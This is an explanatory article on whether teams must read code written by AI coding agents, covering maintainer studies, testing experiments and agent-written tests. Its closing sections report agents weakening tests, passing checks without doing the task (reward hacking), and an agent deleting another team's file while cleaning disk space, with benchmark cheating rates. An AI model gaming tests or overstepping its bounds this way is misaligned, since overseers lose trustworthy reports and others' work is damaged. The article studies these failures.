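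OpenAI's account includes more about what went wrong. Lopopolo estimates that the product took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand, and says that hundreds of people inside the company have used it. But Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the codebase, including bad ones, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They later wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents search for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo says that the team does not yet know whether the design will stay coherent over several years. He gives no defect rate, and OpenAI sells the agent that did the work.

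*Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website about OpenAI's account, draws a more cautious lesson from this kind of work. It says a good set of automatic guides and checks should direct people's effort to where it matters most, and need not aim to remove people completely.

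## The case for reading the code, and for reading some of it

In July 2025, the month StrongDM's team began, HumanLayer also stopped reading the code its agents wrote. The company made software for planning and supervising agents' work. Its founder, Dex Horthy, now tells other teams to keep reading the code. In *Why Software Factories Fail*, Horthy (2026) attributes such failures to the way AI companies train their models, and argues that better tests, more loops and extra AI reviewers can't make up for that training.

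### What training rewards

AI companies improve coding models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Horthy illustrates the scoring with SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of repair tasks that he estimates take about 15 minutes each. In one task, a program called fastlane crashes because it doesn't check for an empty value. The model gets the code from before a human fixed the bug, but not the fix or the tests for it. Afterward, the evaluator undoes any changes the model made to test files, adds the hidden tests and runs them with the old ones. The attempt scores one if every test passes and zero otherwise.

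This procedure blocks the cruder kinds of cheating, such as deleting a test. But the score doesn't depend on how the model fixed the fault. Suppose a model in training makes ten attempts at the shop's discount rule. In five, it edits the function that the checkout and the invoices share, and two of those attempts break an older test. In the other five, it writes a separate copy of the rule for the invoices, and all five pass. Copying scored better, so training makes copying more likely, even though the shop then has to maintain the rule in two places.

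The second copy causes trouble when the shop raises the threshold, perhaps a year later. By then, Horthy argues, it is very hard to trace the trouble to the decision that caused it and lower that decision's score. The programmer Kent Beck, in *Genie Tarpit*, also thinks that AI adds features now in ways that make later changes harder, but he blames the mediocre code that models learned from.

Horthy infers how companies train their models from how public benchmarks score them. He acknowledges that companies have to keep training and benchmark tasks separate, but thinks the two are similar in form. Some newer benchmarks score more than test results. In FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, a model also judges whether the code follows quality rules. If companies train on scores like that, models are penalized somewhat for bad structure. Horthy expects only limited gains, because a model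 that could recognize good code would probably have written it in the first place. That reasoning seems hasty, because people often notice faults in a colleague's code that they would have made themselves, and checking only for duplicated logic is easier than building a feature.

Horthy's claim that no amount of checking machinery can help is also too strong. The OpenAI team's automatic checks reject code that crosses its program's layers in the wrong direction, and they work regardless of what the model learned in training. However, they catch only the structural faults that someone thought to describe. Horthy himself says that HumanLayer will soon offer "better verifiers for software quality". He accepts that better models may one day solve the problem, but concludes that "for now we're stuck reading the code".

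The older studies of code review partly support him, because the kind of fault that reviewers found most often doesn't show up in a score based only on tests.

### What happened at HumanLayer

Horthy also argues from a trial at his own company, HumanLayer. The trial lasted three or four months and produced 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy*, an article based on a September 2026 interview. The code included four processes that passed messages to one another in several different ways. Eventually HumanLayer hit a fault that its agents could not fix, however carefully Horthy instructed them. With the site down and users angry, he had to look for the cause in code he had stopped reading three months earlier. HumanLayer abandoned the whole codebase.

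This is one company's account, without defect counts. The team also deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover, which was a harsher test than at OpenAI, where engineers spent their Fridays cleaning up. The models dated from mid-2025. Horthy says that models have since become much better at one-off problems but not at keeping a codebase in good shape, though he admitted in the talk that he could not prove this because no good benchmark measured it. He has since tried several newer models on a small part of SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own code, but he doesn't consider the results conclusive.

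Like the OpenAI engineers, Horthy finds that agents copy bad patterns, so one poor decision leads to others. A reader who catches the first duplicated rule may therefore prevent several more.

Horthy's remedy is to plan more so that reading the code takes less time. Before an agent starts on a large change, the team agrees on the problem and how the parts of the system will fit together, then on the main functions and which ones call which, and finally on the order of the work and the tests for each step. Small changes still go straight to the agent. Horthy estimates that 30 minutes of planning can save hours of review, because the reviewer only has to confirm decisions the team has already made. If the shop's developers agree in advance that the checkout and the invoices will share one discount function, a reviewer can check for that in seconds.

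On Heavybit's *Ep. #12, The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, Horthy says his company went from "just read the plans and don't read the code" to doubting that models could write good code unattended.

HumanLayer sold a tool for this kind of planning, so Horthy had a commercial reason to recommend it. On 4 November 2026, Factory (2026), which sells autonomous coding agents, announced that it was acquiring HumanLayer. Horthy now works for a company whose business is software factories. He may not have changed his mind, since the features Factory plans to adopt from HumanLayer include shared work on plans and design documents.

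PostHog makes tools for analyzing how people use software. Its *Can software factories actually work?* (2026) instead argues that agents design badly because they receive a finished ticket and know little about the product's users, and that they would choose better if they could see customers' complaints and live usage data. That information could help with the shop's refunds if customers had complained about them, but it wouldn't give an agent a reason to avoid making a second copy of the discount rule, because customers never see the copy.

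### Understanding the system and answering for it

Even if agents wrote well-structured code and the tests kept passing, a team that never read the code would gradually stop knowing how its system worked. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani calls the result "comprehension debt", the widening gap between how much code exists and how much of it any human still understands.

*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) explains that a senior engineer used to be able to read code faster than a junior could write it. Review therefore kept pace without anyone planning for it, and the team learned how the system fitted together by reading each other's changes. Agents now write code faster than a senior engineer can read it.

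A team can recover some understanding when it needs it, for instance by asking an agent to explain the code. That works until something breaks that the agent can't explain either, as happened at HumanLayer. Reading the code beforehand prepares the team for such failures, so it becomes less valuable as they become rarer. Its value also depends on how long the system can be down while somebody learns the code. A hospital might not be able to go without its prescription system for an afternoon, even if a shop could manage without its own system for that long.

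Stanford Law School applies the principle that someone must be able to trace a system's output to a responsible party. It finds that StrongDM's design makes this difficult because no human reviewed the code behind a given result. The shop owes its customer $45 whether or not anyone read the refund code. But if she asks why she got the wrong amount, a developer who has read the code can probably answer sooner, and can say whether other customers have the same problem.

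### Reading some of it

Reading all the code is difficult because there is so much of it. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that at Meta significant lines per change rose by 106% in a year and changes per developer per month rose by 51%, which together mean roughly three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling. Houck's earlier research found that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review, which is less than three hours of a 40-hour week.

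In *The Code Nobody Reads*, from September 2026, Osmani takes a position between Horthy's and StrongDM's. Two years earlier he had advised developers to review every line of generated code. He now expects line-by-line reading to end for most code in every industry, as each industry finds other reasons to trust what agents write. When Thorsten Ball predicted that code review would die, Osmani replied that line-by-line reading would end for a lot of code, but that someone would still have to decide what ships and take responsibility for it. Osmani says he is not neutral because he helps build a tool that writes code.

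He compares agents with older code generators, which engineers could certify once and then trust. An agent doesn't reliably give the same answer twice, so if it writes a good discount rule on Monday, that is weak evidence that its refund code will be good on Tuesday. Trust has to come from checking each change. He thinks how fast a team or an industry can stop reading code depends on how hard it is to check work nobody has read and to undo failures that the checks miss.

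In the shop, the discount rule is easy to check, because anyone can work out the right total for an order. If it goes wrong, the shop can restore the old version within minutes and absorb the cost of a day's mistaken discounts. New wording for product recommendations is harder to check, because no single answer is right, but it is just as easy to withdraw. If a change to who can see customers' addresses goes wrong, the shop cannot take back the addresses that have leaked. Under Osmani's rule, the shop would stop reading the discount code long before it stopped reading the address code.

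Some of his other advice is stricter. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, he lets agents' code go unread only where a check takes little effort, runs often and is hard to fake. He wants people to keep watching login systems, billing and the interfaces that other companies' programs depend on. The discount rule is billing code, so the shop would have to decide whether an easy check is enough in such a sensitive area. *Agentic Code Review* also takes into account how long the code will be used and how many people need to understand it. Weighing how hard a change is to check and undo may not cover that last consideration, because a change can be easy to check and undo even when five developers don't know how it works.

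It's hard to disagree that people will stop reading code once they have other good reasons to trust it. People disagree about whether those reasons exist yet, for which code, and what it would take to get them. Osmani says that nobody can tell from predictions like Ball's how fast the change will come or in which parts of the industry. But according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The end of manual code review?*, the chief executive of JetBrains, which makes programming tools, thinks manual review could disappear within two years. The engineer Charity Majors (2026), in *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, had to explain that she was not telling everyone to drop code review right now.

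PostHog takes the middle position in practice. Agents write about 70% of its pull requests, and people still skim at least 80% of those.

### A theory of how review shapes the outcome

To build their theory of review, Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, kept those about code review, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. A language model labelled the claims in each document from three viewpoints (neutral, critical of AI's effect on review, and appreciative of it) and attached a quotation to every label. The researchers then worked out by hand how the claims were related.

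The result has 26 constructs, such as review load, review depth and code quality, and 67 relationships between them. Its central claim is that review determines whether an agent makes software better or worse, and that the outcome depends on the team's expertise and how it organizes its reviews.

Several of the relationships form loops. For example, when agents produce more changes than reviewers can handle, reviewers skim. Skimming teaches them little about spotting subtle faults, so their skill stops growing and they become less able to review the next batch properly.

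Another loop involves knowledge of the particular codebase. A reviewer who skims the shop's discount code doesn't learn that refunds depend on it. When an agent later changes refunds, that reviewer will have trouble noticing a mistake, and approving the change without understanding it adds to the code the team doesn't understand. This can happen to an excellent programmer too. The Microsoft survey supports one part of the loop, the link between knowing the files and giving deeper feedback.

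Agarwal and colleagues also propose that reviewing plans for intent and architecture instead of reading the code increases comprehension debt, even when reviewers work carefully, because nobody learns how the individual lines behave. But close reading is also difficult. Practitioners report that agents' code looks polished, which makes reviewers less wary, and that nobody can tell them why the agent wrote it as it did.

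All of this is what people argue. The researchers did not measure whether any of it happens, and they call the theory proposed, not validated. Their sources overrepresent enthusiastic early adopters and companies with something to sell, some of the documents may be AI-written, and another team might have drawn the relationships differently. A loop that many practitioners describe may be weak in practice, or easy to break with a good review policy. The theory is most useful for showing what researchers would have to measure.

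### The disputed questions

The advocates of reading everything, something and nothing disagree on four questions that evidence could help settle.

- What do passing tests show? StrongDM's team infers that its software works from how it behaves in thousands of scenarios. Horthy thinks code can pass every one of them and still be expensive to keep.
- Are agents' tests honest and independent of the code? An agent that misreads the specification may repeat the mistake in its tests, and an agent under pressure to pass may weaken them.
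- Does unread code decay? Horthy thinks agents begin to struggle with a codebase after three to six months. McCarthy thinks newer models correct more than they spoil.
- How does unread code fare in use? Neither StrongDM nor HumanLayer has published a defect rate, so their opposite conclusions rest on each team's own experience.

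## What passing tests show and what they miss

For example, a bookshop might charge $8 for shipping but ship orders of $50 or more for free. Its pricing program has two tests. One checks that the total for $20 of books is $28, and the other checks that the total for $80 of books is $80. Both pass, which shows that the program prices those two orders correctly. The shop still has to assume that the program treats every order under $50 like the $20 one and every larger order like the $80 one.

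Now suppose the program waives shipping only on orders of more than $50. A customer who spends exactly $50 pays $58, and both tests still pass. There are 20,000 possible totals from one cent to $200, and the program gets one of them wrong. If the shop tested 1,000 of them at random, it would have a 5% chance of finding the fault. Customers would probably find it sooner, because people add a book to their order to reach $50.

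Somebody also has to know the correct total for each order. A tester who thinks the offer starts above $50 will write $58 as the expected total for a $50 order, so the faulty program will pass and a correct one will fail.

### Coverage and the mutation score

Coverage is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. One of the three lines in the bookshop's rule compares the order with $50, another sets the charge to $0, and the third sets it to $8. The $80 order runs the comparison and the $0 line, so alone it covers two-thirds of the lines. The $20 order runs the comparison and the $8 line, which brings coverage to 100%. If somebody changes "at least 50" to "more than 50", the two orders still run the same lines and coverage stays at 100%.

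Low coverage is a useful warning, because a line that no test runs could do anything. High coverage is much weaker evidence. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had people test small programs and recorded how much of each program their tests ran. The average was 97%, and coverage had no correlation with the number of faults people found. (With most testers so close to 100%, there was little variation for a correlation to pick up.)

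Mutation testing is a stricter check. A tool, or sometimes a person, plants small faults in the program one at a time and runs the tests on each altered version. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that the tests detect, excluding any that don't change what the program does. The table shows seven planted faults in the bookshop's rule.

| Planted fault | Tests at $20 and $80 | With a $50 test added | With a $49.99 test added too |
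|---|---|---|---|
| "At least 50" becomes "more than 50" | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| "At least 50" becomes "less than 50" | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| 50 becomes 60 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| 50 becomes 40 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The $0 charge becomes $8 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The $8 charge becomes $0 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The $0 charge becomes minus $0 | Changes nothing | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |
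| **Mutation score** | 3 of 6 (50%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |

Minus zero is still zero, so no test could detect the last fault, and it doesn't count. The original two tests have 100% coverage but miss three of the other six faults. With two more tests, one on each side of the threshold, the suite catches all six.

Tests with a perfect mutation score can still miss a requirement that nobody coded, because the planted faults are small edits to existing code. Suppose the shop never meant to ship abroad for free, but nobody wrote a line about foreign addresses. With no such line to alter, the tests can score 100% while the shop loses money on every large parcel to Australia.

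### What maintainers rejected after the tests had passed

Both measures describe the tests and don't show whether a project's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to merge, would want the code that passes them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers that question in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. An agent's attempt succeeds if it passes hidden tests, as in the SWE-bench tasks that Horthy describes. The study therefore resembles judging code only by held-out tests that people wrote.

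METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which builds documentation) and one from pytest (which runs tests). They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs) on GitHub, but METR didn't tell them which PRs came from AI. The AI-written PRs came from Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude 4 Opus and GPT-5. The maintainers either accepted each PR or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

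The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rejected patches were probably close to mergeable, since the maintainers rated the human patches as about 90% of the way there on average. METR took 68% as the best score anyone could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its attempts accepted would score 50%.

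After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the score from the automated tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the PRs that pass the tests.

The 24-point gap amounts to about half of the PRs that passed because, by METR's counts, the models passed the tests on only about 56% of the tasks. Subtracting the unadjusted gap of 34.9 points leaves about 21%, so the maintainers accepted roughly 37% of the PRs that had passed. They accepted 68% of the human patches, and 37 is about 55% of 68. The maintainers therefore rejected about 63 of every 100 PRs that passed, or about 45 after adjusting for how strict they were with human work.

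The adjustment is based on only 47 patches, so the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 18 and 30 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

The tests seldom rejected valid fixes. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one issue. METR did not choose these patches at random, but the result suggests that a failing test is much stronger evidence that a patch is bad than a passing test is that it is good. Someone who steps in only when a test fails has good reason to step in then, but will still miss many problems in code that passes.

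### Which rejections a better test could have prevented

METR sorted most of the rejections into three groups. PRs in the first group did not fix the issue, or their fix had bugs. Those in the second broke code elsewhere in the project. Those in the third were rejected for code quality, for instance because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

When the core function fails or other code breaks, the program does something wrong, so a better test could in principle have caught it. In the bookshop example, a test at $50 would have been enough. But these PRs had already passed the existing tests, and maintainers found the faults by reading the code. A team that wants to skip that reading needs another way to identify the cases its tests miss.

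Faults in code quality, such as the duplicated discount rule, leave the program's results unchanged, so tests of those results cannot detect them. The automatic code checks that the OpenAI team and Martin use can find some of these faults, but a team that judges code purely by what it does will not run those checks.

The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than 3.5, but more of its passing PRs had faults in their core function. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. The better test scores therefore partly reflected a shift from problems that tests catch to problems they miss. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on code quality, which fits poorly with Horthy's argument that quality lags when models are trained on test results. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than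 the Anthropic models.

### How far the result reaches

METR does not claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a PR after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. An agent can usually remove code that repeats an existing function once it is told about the repetition, but someone or something has to notice it first.

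The reviews were also somewhat artificial. The maintainers had no continuous integration, so they had to take METR's word that the tests had passed. The issues were old, and the maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches. METR's instruction to ignore missing tests, which would normally be a reason to ask for changes, favored the agents.

The human patches changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about large features. The projects are also mature libraries with demanding standards. A maintainer's rejection does not mean the code would have failed in use, and a company with one developer might reasonably accept code that scikit-learn's maintainers would reject.

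METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it treats that as weak evidence. The difference shrinks and loses statistical significance when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. A contributor to the online discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* objects that the sample mixes flagship models with smaller ones and leaves out a noticeable jump in quality around Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. That is a good reason to distrust the trend, but it does not affect the gap between test scores and acceptance for the models METR tested.

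### The smaller study from August 2025

METR had made a similar comparison in August 2025, with 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden human-written tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read 15 of the PRs, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

| Problem | 11 PRs that failed the tests | 4 PRs that passed | Could a test of behavior catch it? |
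|---|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 | Yes |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 4 of 4 | No, but coverage or mutation testing could |
| Documentation missing or wrong | 89% | 3 of 4 | No |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 3 of 4 | No, but a formatting tool could |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 2 of 4 | Mostly no |

Apart from core function, the PRs that passed the tests had much the same problems as those that failed. Four PRs are too few to establish this, but we would expect it if passing tests had little to do with a PR's other qualities.

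The researchers estimated that a passing PR would take 26 minutes to bring up to standard, and that the average across all 15 PRs was 42 minutes. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks. On these rough estimates, a passing PR left about a third of the work to do. This is more useful than saying that none were mergeable, which makes a missing paragraph of documentation look as bad as a broken function.

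The March study was stronger in most respects, with real maintainers, a human baseline, five models and 95 tasks. But its changes were much smaller than those in the August study, where the human versions of the PRs averaged over 500 lines, and it did not count missing tests against a PR. These differences probably explain part of the rise in acceptable PRs, from none in August to more than a third of those that passed the tests in March.

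### What newer models score

As of September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% and two other models above 96%. The company no longer runs the benchmark on new models. These automated scores don't measure how many of the fixes a maintainer would merge.

Some newer benchmarks try to score that directly. Snorkel AI (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had tied on its Senior SWE-Bench, each with a "tasteful solve rate" of 34.7%. A tasteful solve requires more than working code. Each model succeeded on 33 tasks. At least one succeeded on 55, but all three succeeded on only 13, so on the other 42 some of the models produced a tasteful solution and others did not.

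Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark scores code quality as well as behavior. More than 20 maintainers of 36 projects supplied its criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, one model's results implied that 86.6% of its pull requests would be rejected. That figure depends heavily on task difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 scored a little over half on the broadest of the benchmark's three task sets.

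These results aren't directly comparable with the 97%, because the tasks are different and harder, and some of the failures must be code that doesn't work. METR avoids this problem by having people review the PRs that passed. Still, Claude Opus 5 scores close to the maximum on the older tests and far below it on Snorkel AI's, so code quality seems to have remained a problem for 2026 models.

### Reading against testing in controlled experiments

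The maintainers in METR's study read code that had already passed its tests, so the study shows what problems reading can find after testing, but it doesn't show what reading misses. Controlled experiments have compared reading and testing directly by giving people programs with known faults and counting how many they find with each method.

The best known is Basili and Selby's, published in 1987. Their 74 participants were 42 advanced students and 32 professional programmers from NASA and one of its contractors. The four programs ran from 145 to 365 lines and contained 34 faults, many left over from the programs' original development. One fault, similar to the bookshop's, made a program that should have indexed only words of more than three letters also index words of exactly three.

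Each participant used three methods, each on a different program. In code reading, they worked out what each part of the code did, combined these into a description of the whole program and compared it with the specification. In specification-based testing, they chose inputs from the specification, including boundary values, without seeing the code. In coverage-based testing, they wrote inputs to run every statement, and only afterward saw the specification and checked the outputs.

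The professionals found an average of 5.1 of the roughly nine faults in each program by reading the code, compared with 4.5 by specification-based testing and 3.3 by coverage-based testing. Reading was also faster, at 3.3 faults an hour compared with 1.8 for either kind of testing. But among the students, reading tied with specification-based testing in one group, and all three methods did about equally well in the other.

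The methods were good at different things. The table gives the average share of faults that all 74 participants found.

| Kind of fault | Reading | Specification-based testing | Coverage-based testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption about another part of the program | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Wrong path through the program | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Something left out | 56% | 61% | 39% |
| All faults | 54% | 55% | 41% |

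Readers were best at finding faults caused by wrong assumptions about other parts of the program. The refund fault in the earlier discount example is one of these. But Basili and Selby's readers could see the whole program, not just a diff.

Specification-based testing was best at catching wrong paths, such as those caused by a mistaken condition. Coverage-based testing, which chooses inputs to run existing lines and so is poorly suited to finding missing ones, did worst on omissions. In one program that had omissions, 44% of the people using this method found none.

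The professionals also estimated, on average, that they had found 75% of the faults, but they had found about 50%. Code readers' estimates followed their results fairly closely, while the estimates of those who tested from the specification, without seeing the code, had no correlation with their results. A mutation score would have given these testers at least some idea of how well they had done.

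### Why later experiments favored testing

In Basili and Selby's experiment, testers compared the outputs with the specification by eye. In the two groups where the researchers measured what testers overlooked, the test inputs exposed 68% of the faults on average, but testers noticed only 70% of those, or about 48% of all faults. If they had noticed every fault their inputs exposed, they would have found more than the code readers, who found 54%. An automated test catches a wrong output, provided that someone has specified the correct one.

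A later series of experiments supports this explanation. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, Juristo, Vegas and colleagues ran the comparison eight times with students at four universities. In equivalence partitioning, testers divide the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and try an example from each, much as the bookshop did with $20 and $80. In branch testing, they try to make every decision in the program go both ways. Equivalence partitioning was about 79% effective, branch testing about 78%, and code reading 47%.

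But the researchers gave testers credit for writing a test that exposed a fault, even if they didn't notice the wrong output, while readers had to report the fault itself. That measure suits a modern automated suite with correct expected results, but it favored the testers over the readers. The participants were also students, and Basili and Selby had found no advantage for reading among students either.

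Other experiments also produced conflicting results. In *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*, Lott and Rombach (1996) compared Basili and Selby's results with those of three other experiments. Hetzel's 39 participants did worse by reading code than by testing it. Myers found no significant difference between methods among 59 IBM developers, who on average located only a third of the known faults. Kamsties and Lott found no significant difference in how many failures students detected with each method, although specification-based testing was the quickest. Results varied widely with the person and the program, and people often missed at least half of the faults whichever method they used.

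All of these experiments leave out much of what reviewers do, because they count only faults that change a program's behavior. A reader gets no credit for noticing duplicated logic or a misleading name. The reading is also far more careful than in most reviews. Basili and Selby's professionals read roughly 85 lines an hour, spending about 2.75 hours on each program, which is about as long as testing took. At that pace, it would take 27 hours to read one day's output per engineer at OpenAI, which is about 2,300 lines.

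### How far reading and testing overlap

Whether reading code is worth adding to testing depends more on whether the two methods find different faults than on which finds more. Suppose a program has 20 faults and each method finds 11. If both find the same 11, reading adds nothing to what the tests found. If the methods find faults independently of each other, together they should find about 16.

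The experiments suggest that testing and inspection find only some of the same defects. *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques* (Roper, Wood and Miller, 1997) repeated the three-way comparison with 47 students. The methods were about equally effective alone, but combinations were consistently much more effective. *Detection or isolation of defects?* (Runeson and Andrews, 2003) also found that testing and inspection turned up different defects. Testing detected more of them, but inspection located the cause of a larger share of those it detected. This advantage of inspection matters most when an agent can't trace a failure to its cause, as happened at HumanLayer.

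Some of the benefit of combining methods may come from having a second person look. Juristo and colleagues found that every fault was caught by at least one person, and that different people using the same testing method caught different faults. They suggest combining several people's tests. A second tester might therefore find some of the faults in behavior that a person reading the code would find.

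Runeson, Andersson and colleagues (2006) reviewed 12 studies in *What do we know about defect detection methods* and called the results somewhat inconclusive. They advised inspecting requirements and designs, testing code, and treating the methods as possibly complementary. This is close to what teams like StrongDM's now do, except that the advice also calls for people to examine the design. In the bookshop example, a colleague who read only the shipping policy could ask about parcels to Australia before anyone had written any code.

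## Whether tests can be trusted when agents write them too

METR's study relied on hidden tests that people had written, but under test-only review the coding agent usually writes the tests along with the code. A passing test can then mislead the developer because it checks nothing relevant to the change, because it shares the code's misreading of the specification, or because the agent made it pass without doing the task.

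### Tests that pass with or without the change

A test written for a change should normally fail on the old code and pass on the new. Before the online shop introduced its 10% discount, an order with $120 of goods came to $128 with shipping, so a test that expects $116 fails on the old program and passes on the new one. A test that expects $88 for an order with $80 of goods passes on both, so if the agent wrote only that test, a missing discount would go undetected.

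Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, applied this check to performance fixes, changes meant to make a program faster or use less memory. They found 1,262 such fixes among the agent PRs in the AIDev collection, which by then extended to October 2025. They chose 30 merged fixes that changed a test file and that they could build and measure. For each fix, they ran the program versions from before and after the change 12 times at each of three workload sizes, and ran the fix's own tests on both versions.

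The tests for 28 of the 30 fixes ran on the old code, and in 17 of those cases they passed. Only two fixes had tests that failed because of the old code's poor performance.

Eighteen fixes delivered the gain by the study's criterion, which required the new version to beat the old one by at least 5% at the largest workload. The difference also had to be statistically significant and consistent with any specific gain claimed in the PR. Three more fixes improved the program by less than claimed, six showed no gain of at least 5%, and three made it slower.

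Some tests set time limits that almost any code would meet. An agent added a test to the build tool Rsbuild that allowed 100 milliseconds for a job the old code finished in about 0.04 milliseconds, so the program could become 2,000 times slower and still pass. A test for the scheduling program Cal.com had a better limit of two seconds, where the pull request reported a drop from about six seconds to 0.07 seconds. That test would fail if the old code returned, but it would still pass if the program lost most of its new speed.

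The 17 of 28 sets of agent-written tests can still be useful. Slow code usually gives the right answers already, so a test of those answers should pass on both versions, and it still protects the program against breakage. But that protection had gaps too. Qi and colleagues generated extra tests for the changed lines and found that 14 of the 30 fixes changed the program's behavior in ways the PR did not mention. In ten of these, the new version failed or gave a different result on inputs that the function was meant to handle. One fix introduced a faster search that could miss an entry, depending on the order the entries arrived in, and the project had to repair it later.

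The sample is small and dates from 2025, and the researchers chose fixes they could run without a network or a database.

Some agent-written changes have no matching test at all. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, built a tool that identifies the kinds of work in a PR and looks for evidence that somebody checked each one. They applied it to 3,648 agent PRs. Of those that changed program logic, 37.2% had no matching unit test (a test of one small piece of code), either in the PR or already in the project. The tool matches tests to changes by a fixed rule that relies partly on file names, so a match doesn't show that the test runs the changed lines. The tool also used a language model to judge whether a PR contained evidence that its requirement had been met. It found none in 71.6% of the PRs where the question applied.

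Dautovi and Wu matched 1,454 agent pull requests with human ones from the same projects. They found that 42.3% of the agents' logic changes lacked a corresponding unit test, compared with 48.4% of the humans'.

All these rates are provisional because the tool failed validation. Dautovi and Wu had required it to agree with human labels at least 80% of the time, but on 25 PRs it agreed 44% of the time about unit tests and 4% about requirements. The two human raters also hardly agreed with each other. The 71.6% is therefore very weak evidence. The 37.2% is at least repeatable, since the rule gives the same answer every time.

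Running each new test on the old code first is an easy way to catch irrelevant tests. Chauhan requires this for bug fixes, and Qi and colleagues recommend it for performance tests. For a new feature with no old version to compare, a mutation score serves a similar purpose, with deliberately planted faults taking the place of the old code. However, neither check exposes a misreading of the requirements, such as discounting gift cards as if they were goods. A test that expects a $100 card to cost $90 fails on the old code and passes on the new code, just as a good test would.

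### When the tests repeat the code's mistake

A made-up example helps show the effect of mistakes shared by code and its tests. Suppose that an agent gets 10% of its changes wrong and that its tests miss a fifth of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 changes, 100 are wrong and 20 of those pass the tests, which is 2% of all changes. This assumes that whatever caused the errors in the code didn't also affect the tests.

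Now suppose that half of the errors come from misreadings that the agent repeats in its tests. All 50 of those errors pass. The tests also miss a fifth of the other 50, so ten more pass. The total is 60, or 6% of all changes. That is three times as many as before, even though the agent makes no more mistakes and its tests catch the same fraction of the other errors.

The share of all changes that are wrong and still pass the tests is *e* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*), where *e* is the share of changes that are wrong, *s* is the share of those errors that the tests repeat, and *m* is the share of the remaining errors that the tests miss. The figures in the table are all illustrative, with *e* kept at 10% while *s* and *m* vary.

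| Errors that the tests repeat | Tests miss a fifth of the rest | Tests miss a tenth of the rest | Tests miss none of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| A quarter | 4% | 3.25% | 2.5% |
| Half | 6% | 5.5% | 5% |

Better tests help much less when the tests share the code's misreadings. In the top row, halving the miss rate halves the number of faulty changes that pass. In the bottom row, halving it stops only five of the 60, and perfect tests would stop ten. Someone who checked the tests' expected results and caught a quarter of the shared misreadings would stop 12 or 13 faulty changes. They wouldn't need to read the diff, because an expected result like "a $100 gift card costs $90" looks wrong to anyone who knows the shop's policy.

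The real value of *s* must depend a lot on the specification. A single sentence about "goods" is much easier to misread than a rule with worked examples. It also depends on who writes the tests, because an agent that has just written the code is likely to repeat its interpretation in the tests.

### How often agents cheat

This kind of cheating is usually called reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The broadest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

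*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating more broadly than tampering with tests. Cheating also includes other ways of interfering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a file another team was still using. The table gives some of the results.

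| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
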